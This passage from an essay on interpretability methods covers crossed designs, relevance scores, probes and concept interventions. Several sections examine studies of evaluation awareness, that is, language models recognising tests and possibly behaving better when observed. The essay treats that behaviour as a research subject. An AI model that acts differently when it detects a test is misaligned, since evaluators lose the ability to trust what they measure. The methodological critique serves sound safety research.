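If a model reasons with the concept of criminality, the effect should still appear when the text describes an armed robbery without using the word, and disappear when the text uses the word but makes clear that it doesn't apply. The effect should also depend sensibly on other facts, so that murder counts for more than stealing a loaf of bread, and a forced confession counts for little. These predictions should hold over many cases, including kinds that played no part in finding the effect. A model that met them might still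 work very differently from a person thinking about crime, but it would be using information about guilt and not just a word.

### Crossing the word with the fact

In ordinary text, people who are called criminals are usually guilty of something, so it is hard to tell whether a model is responding to the word or to the guilt. A crossed design separates the two by using four versions of each dilemma, one for each combination of label and guilt. The table shows invented results for three models, as the percentage of cases in which each model spares the group.

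| Version of the dilemma | Follows the word | Follows guilt | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called criminals, guilty | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Called criminals, but cleared | 35% | 49% | 50% |
| Guilty, without the word | 48% | 31% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average effect of the word | −16.5 points | −1 point | −10 points |
| Average effect of guilt | −3.5 points | −19 points | −10 points |

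A researcher who made only the natural comparison, between the top version and "neither", would find the same 20-point difference in all three models and might attribute all of it to criminality.

The other two versions show the difference. In the model that follows the word, the label lowers sparing by 18 points when the group is guilty (from 48% to 30%) and by 15 points when it is not (from 50% to 35%), or 16.5 points on average. Guilt lowers sparing by 5 points with the label and by 2 without it, or 3.5 points on average. This model's decision therefore depends mostly on the word.

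The averages are misleading for the model that needs both word and guilt, because each appears to have a moderate effect although neither has any effect alone. Such a model responds correctly to a denial but fails to detect a crime described in other words. Authors should therefore report all four results as well as the averages.

Detecting a small effect requires many cases. With 100 independent answers per version, the standard error of the 3.5-point guilt effect would be about 4.8 points, so the effect could easily be noise. With 1,000 answers per version, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

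A cautious reader might still treat the cleared group a little worse, because an accusation is some evidence of guilt even after an acquittal. A cleaner version would use the word without accusing anybody, for example as the name of the group's football team. Descriptions of guilt that avoid the label may still contain words the model has learned to penalize, such as "robbed". Using many descriptions that share few words would make it less plausible that such penalties explain the result.

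### A crossed design for being tested

Researchers have built a crossed design for another concept, being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. It matters because a model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than afterwards. Much of the evidence for it comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, objected that test prompts also tend to look different, for instance by listing four lettered answers, so a probe might detect only the layout.

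Devbunova started with benchmark questions and users' chat messages, then added the two missing combinations of purpose and form. A language model rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as test prompts in casual form. A standard probe was trained only to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, and a second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test, based on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

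| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Chat messages | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe's output tracked the layout almost perfectly. Rewriting chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so tone was not the cause.

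*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second training method as recovering a genuine signal of context, which seems too generous. Devbunova tested this probe on new prompts from the same four collections, and the opening line of a dialogue may contain no sign that it belongs to a test. A probe that identifies such lines 100% of the time has probably learned what lines from that dataset look like. Devbunova's probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests. Real users could send the same harmful requests, so this is not clearly a mistake, but it leaves no evidence that the probe recognises kinds of tests it was not trained on.

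*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for layout in another way. Its probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. Layout is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's results, but vocabulary still could, because the test versions can refer explicitly to a benchmark. The researchers could separate the word from the concept by adding a prompt in which a user wants help writing a benchmark, and another that tests the model without mentioning testing.

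### Concentrated scores and lack of understanding

Relevance scores can also lead people to underestimate a model. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, gave language models short texts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They computed Integrated Gradients on 300 prompts for Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium, with a zero baseline and the logit of "Evaluation" minus the logit of "Deployment" as the target. They kept only the scores on the text being judged, not those on the instructions.

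The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total score in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary took this as a sign that the smaller model matches patterns and does not "understand" the evaluation, while the larger one considers the meaning of the whole text.

The concentration of relevance scores cannot show whether a model reasons with the concept. A competent reader of "The court found that she did not take the money" relies heavily on "not", so a model that understands the sentence should also produce concentrated scores. Conversely, a program that understands nothing could add 0.01 for every formal word in a text. If all 100 words were formal, the scores would be spread evenly, and the top 5% of words would hold only 5% of the total.

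One of Singh and Chaudhary's test prompts mentions a city called "Exampleville". Someone who knows what tests look like would notice that name and might need little else to recognize the prompt as a test. A high relevance score on the name would be compatible with both pattern matching and understanding.

The percentage also depends on how negative scores are treated, which the paper does not specify. Suppose three tokens score 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. The top token has 90% of the net total of 1.0, but only 64% of the total of absolute values, 1.4. If one model's scores are more mixed in sign than another's, this choice could change how the two models compare.

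Singh and Chaudhary also edited prompts, which is better evidence because it shows what the models did. They chose 200 prompts that strongly suggested a test and had a language model rewrite them to look like real use. The rewriting changed the answer from "Evaluation" to "Deployment" for 59.5% of prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% with Phi-3 Medium. Phi-3 Mini is the smaller of the two, but smaller models did not always change their answers more often. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the six models in the study, changed its answer for 46.5% of prompts, slightly less often than Phi-3 Medium.

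The edits support the claim that presentation influences these models' judgements, but they don't identify the tokens responsible, because the editor rewrote whole prompts. It removed testing language, replaced generic names with realistic ones, and could turn an exercise into an email or a message between colleagues. A model that understands tests well should also change its answer after such a rewrite, since the new text looks like ordinary use. The editor worked from a list of phrases with high or low relevance scores, but Singh and Chaudhary report no comparison with an editor that lacked the list, so it is unclear whether the scores helped.

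The models' written explanations fit the proposed difference. Layout and artificial-looking details made up 90% of Phi-3 Mini's reasons and 60% of Phi-3 Medium's. Phi-3 Medium more often mentioned known benchmarks or the purpose of the question. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Explanations can also leave out an important influence, as in the study where they rarely mentioned the suggestion about who was in the wrong.

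A crossed version of this study would include a multiple-choice question described as coming from a quiz app with paying users, and a casual email described as a test. If Phi-3 Mini followed the layout in both cases and Phi-3 Medium followed the description, that would support the claimed difference between the models without any relevance scores.

### Exchanging a concept inside the model

Behaviour alone doesn't show how a model computes its answer. To find out, researchers can change the internal state that they think represents a concept. Singh and Chaudhary also tried this, by subtracting a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the state in four layers. This changed the answer for 23.5% of prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 41.0% with Phi-3 Medium.

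They derived the direction from questions such as whether the model knows it is being tested on a benchmark, by comparing its internal states for the answers "Yes" and "No". The direction may therefore represent admitting to knowing about a test, or simply agreeing, rather than recognising a test. They also report no results for random directions of the same size, so some of the changes may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

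Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, used stronger controls, with prompts that require a concept without naming it. One prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. To answer "event horizon", a model presumably has to think of a black hole first.

To find the direction for a concept, they asked the model to keep the concept in mind and followed this with an unrelated sentence about Paris. They averaged the internal states at positions in that sentence, after subtracting what is usually there:

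direction for concept C = Σ αₜ × (hₜ(C) − μₜ)

Here hₜ(C) is the state at position t when the prompt names C, μₜ is the usual state at that position, and the weights αₜ add up to 1.

They then took pairs of prompts that ask the same kind of question about two different concepts. While the model processed one prompt, they removed the direction for its concept and added the direction for the other. The text stayed the same. If the model uses the concept to find its answer, it should now favour the answer to the other prompt. These are the results of 2,400 trials with Llama 3.1 8B:

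| Change to the internal state | Other prompt's answer in the top ten | Original answer still in the top ten | Clean exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one concept and add the other | 45.5% | 17.2% | 38.2% |
| Add only | 39.6% | 38.7% | 22.2% |
| Remove only | 4.0% | 33.1% | 1.7% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% | 89.6% | 1.6% |

In a clean exchange, the other prompt's answer is among the model's ten most likely next words and the original answer is not. The random direction rarely produced a clean exchange, so the result depended on the specific direction used. Removing the original concept suppressed its answer but almost never produced the other prompt's answer, as expected if the added concept supplied the new answer. When directions were derived the same way, the rate of clean exchanges ranged from 15.7% in Qwen3.6-27B to 59.0% in Llama 3.3 70B.

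This result is much closer to showing that the model uses a concept than a relevance score on a word is, because the word was not in the prompt. But the random directions are a control only for adding a direction, not for removing one, so general damage could explain part of the loss of the original answer. A place in the top ten is also a lenient criterion. And "black hole" and "event horizon" often occur together in text, so adding the direction for one may promote the other by association alone. To test this, the researchers could ask different questions about the same concept and check whether adding the same direction produces the right answer to each.

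Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not represent the intermediate concept at all. It could have learned to connect the description directly to the answer, which may be one reason many exchanges failed.

The same method could test the concept of criminality in a language model. The researchers would derive a direction for "criminal", then remove it while the model read a dilemma about an armed robber that did not use the word. If the model's choices depended on guilt, as in the invented example, the rate at which it spared the robber should rise from 31% towards 50%. Removing the direction while the model read a dilemma without a crime should change little, and so should removing a random direction of the same size.

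### Scores for concepts instead of words

Relevance scores for "concepts" can still be scores for words. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, define concepts as the content words of a prompt, such as nouns and verbs. They score each one by removing it, or by replacing it with a neutral word or an opposite, and measuring how much the meaning of the response changes. This avoids high scores on words like "the" and measures the effect on the whole response instead of single tokens, but it has the same limits as any one-word replacement.

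Steerling-8B, the model presented in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has variables for concepts built into it. Its developers at the company Guide Labs labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and inserted a module between the transformer layers and the output. The module divides the logit of each possible output token exactly:

logit = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

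For example, a logit of 5.0 might consist of 2.0 from "crime", 1.2 from "vehicles", 1.3 from other concepts and a remainder of 0.5. Setting the contribution of "crime" to zero would lower the logit to 3.0, as predicted from its score. As in Hase and colleagues' remedy, the developers also trained the model on text with masked tokens, which makes ablation easier to interpret. The loss in performance seems moderate. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

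A variable's score can be exact even if its name is inaccurate. The developers give the example of a variable called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score correctly predicts the effect of changing the variable, but a reader would wrongly attribute the whole effect to sports. The developers call a score causally faithful if it predicts such effects, and semantically faithful if the human description of the variable is also right.

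The module also comes after the transformer layers, so its scores don't explain why a concept was active. The word "criminal" might activate the "crime" variable even when it is a football team's name. The score would then be exact and the variable's name reasonable, but the model would still be responding to the word itself. Researchers could check this by measuring the variable's activity in the four versions of the crossed design.

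Most models have no built-in concepts, so researchers often look for learned ones with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether relevance scores identify the features that matter. They used GPT-2 Small, sentences from film reviews, and 32,768 features from one layer.

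They trained classifiers to predict from the features whether a sentence was positive or negative, then computed Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input for the classifiers' output. To measure the features' real effects, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations between the average scores and the measured effects.

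| Classifier and score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear, the classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network, Shapley values | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network, Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

The average scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects, and none of their correlations with the direction of the effects was distinguishable from zero. For the neural network, the three methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between the methods was therefore weak evidence that they had found the features that influence GPT-2.

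The result is less damaging to attribution methods than it sounds, because the scores explain the classifiers, while the effects were measured on GPT-2. A score can accurately reflect which features a classifier relies on even if GPT-2 itself hardly uses them.

The averaging also removes the direction almost by construction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is

weight × (average activity in the scored sentences − average activity in the background sentences)

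Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in a feature's average activity between them is mostly sampling noise. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and an average activity of 0.50 in the scored sentences and 0.52 in the background. Its average score is 2 × (0.50 − 0.52) = −0.04, even though the feature raises the classifier's output. Slightly different samples could make the score positive. This explains why the classifier's plain weights tracked direction while the average scores did not. Scores for single sentences correlated only weakly with direction, at about 0.1. Averaging signed scores against a background from the same data is therefore an unreliable way to find out which way a feature pushes the output.

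Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested sentences they had edited. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the Shapley values distinguished the features whose activity had changed from the rest with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the AUROC was 0.52. A map of the edited sentence may therefore not show which features the deleted word had supported.

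### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

The hierarchy of claims that Joshi and colleagues use comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate its three levels with a model that refuses some requests:

| Level | What researchers find | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Internal states in a layer predict refusals | Refusal can be predicted from that layer | Whether the model represents refusal there |
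| Intervention | Changing those states changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
| Counterfactual | For one request that the model answered, a certain change would have led it to refuse | A claim about that one run | Whether the same is true of other requests |

On this view, exchanging black holes for another concept shows that the added direction is enough to change some answers, but not that it is necessary, because other parts of the network may be able to have the same effect.

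The name given to a feature also depends on the examples used to choose it. If the honest answers in a dataset are also the formal ones, researchers can't tell from the data whether a feature that is active on them represents honesty or formality. To find out, they need answers that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest, which a crossed design provides.

Joshi and colleagues classify relevance scores as observation. This seems right for gradients but less so for Shapley values, because computing them requires altering the input, and the paper lists changes to the prompt as interventions. The better objection to Shapley values is that they average over many alterations, so they do not give the effect of the one the analyst cares about.

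Their demands on counterfactual claims may also be too strict for simple changes of wording. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. But an experimenter can run a neural network on the same text twice, replacing one word in the second run and keeping everything else the same, including any random numbers used for sampling. Comparing the two outputs shows whether replacing that word makes a difference in that case.

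It is harder to determine what the model would have done if the group had not been criminals, because the rest of the text might also be different. It might no longer mention a prison or say that the group was running from the police. Somebody has to decide which facts would change along with the group's guilt. Joshi and colleagues are right that this requires explicit assumptions, and that running the model more times cannot provide them.

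A more basic objection is that such precision is unnecessary if a method works. Joshi and colleagues attribute this pragmatic view to Nanda and others, who recommend judging methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the second task. The pragmatic view seems sufficient for someone who only wants to reduce needless refusals on a known set of prompts, because the name of the internal feature makes no difference. A claim that a model reasons with a concept is about new cases, so it needs the stricter standard.

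Joshi and colleagues also examined how often papers overstate their evidence. They had language models rate 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models. Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5% had wording that can suggest more than the method supports. A typical example is writing that a model "encodes" something when a probe can only predict it. The share fell to 47% when they excluded claims whose only problem was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit". The raters agreed only moderately, at 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figures describe wording, and the researchers warn against concluding from them that the findings are unreliable.

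### From one case to many

A relevance score applies to one input. For a claim about a model in general, Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing a specific intervention and averaging its effect over a stated collection of inputs. They cite several findings that did not hold for new inputs, including edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when somebody rephrased the question.

An average may still not show how general an effect is. A guilt effect of 3.5 points over 100 dilemmas could mean a small shift in all of them, or a shift of 50 points in seven and none in the other 93, perhaps because those seven mention a weapon. Researchers should report how the effect varies and set aside some types of case for a final test. If guilt lowered sparing by 19 points for robbers but not at all for people convicted of fraud, the model would be using a narrower concept than criminality, perhaps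 violence.
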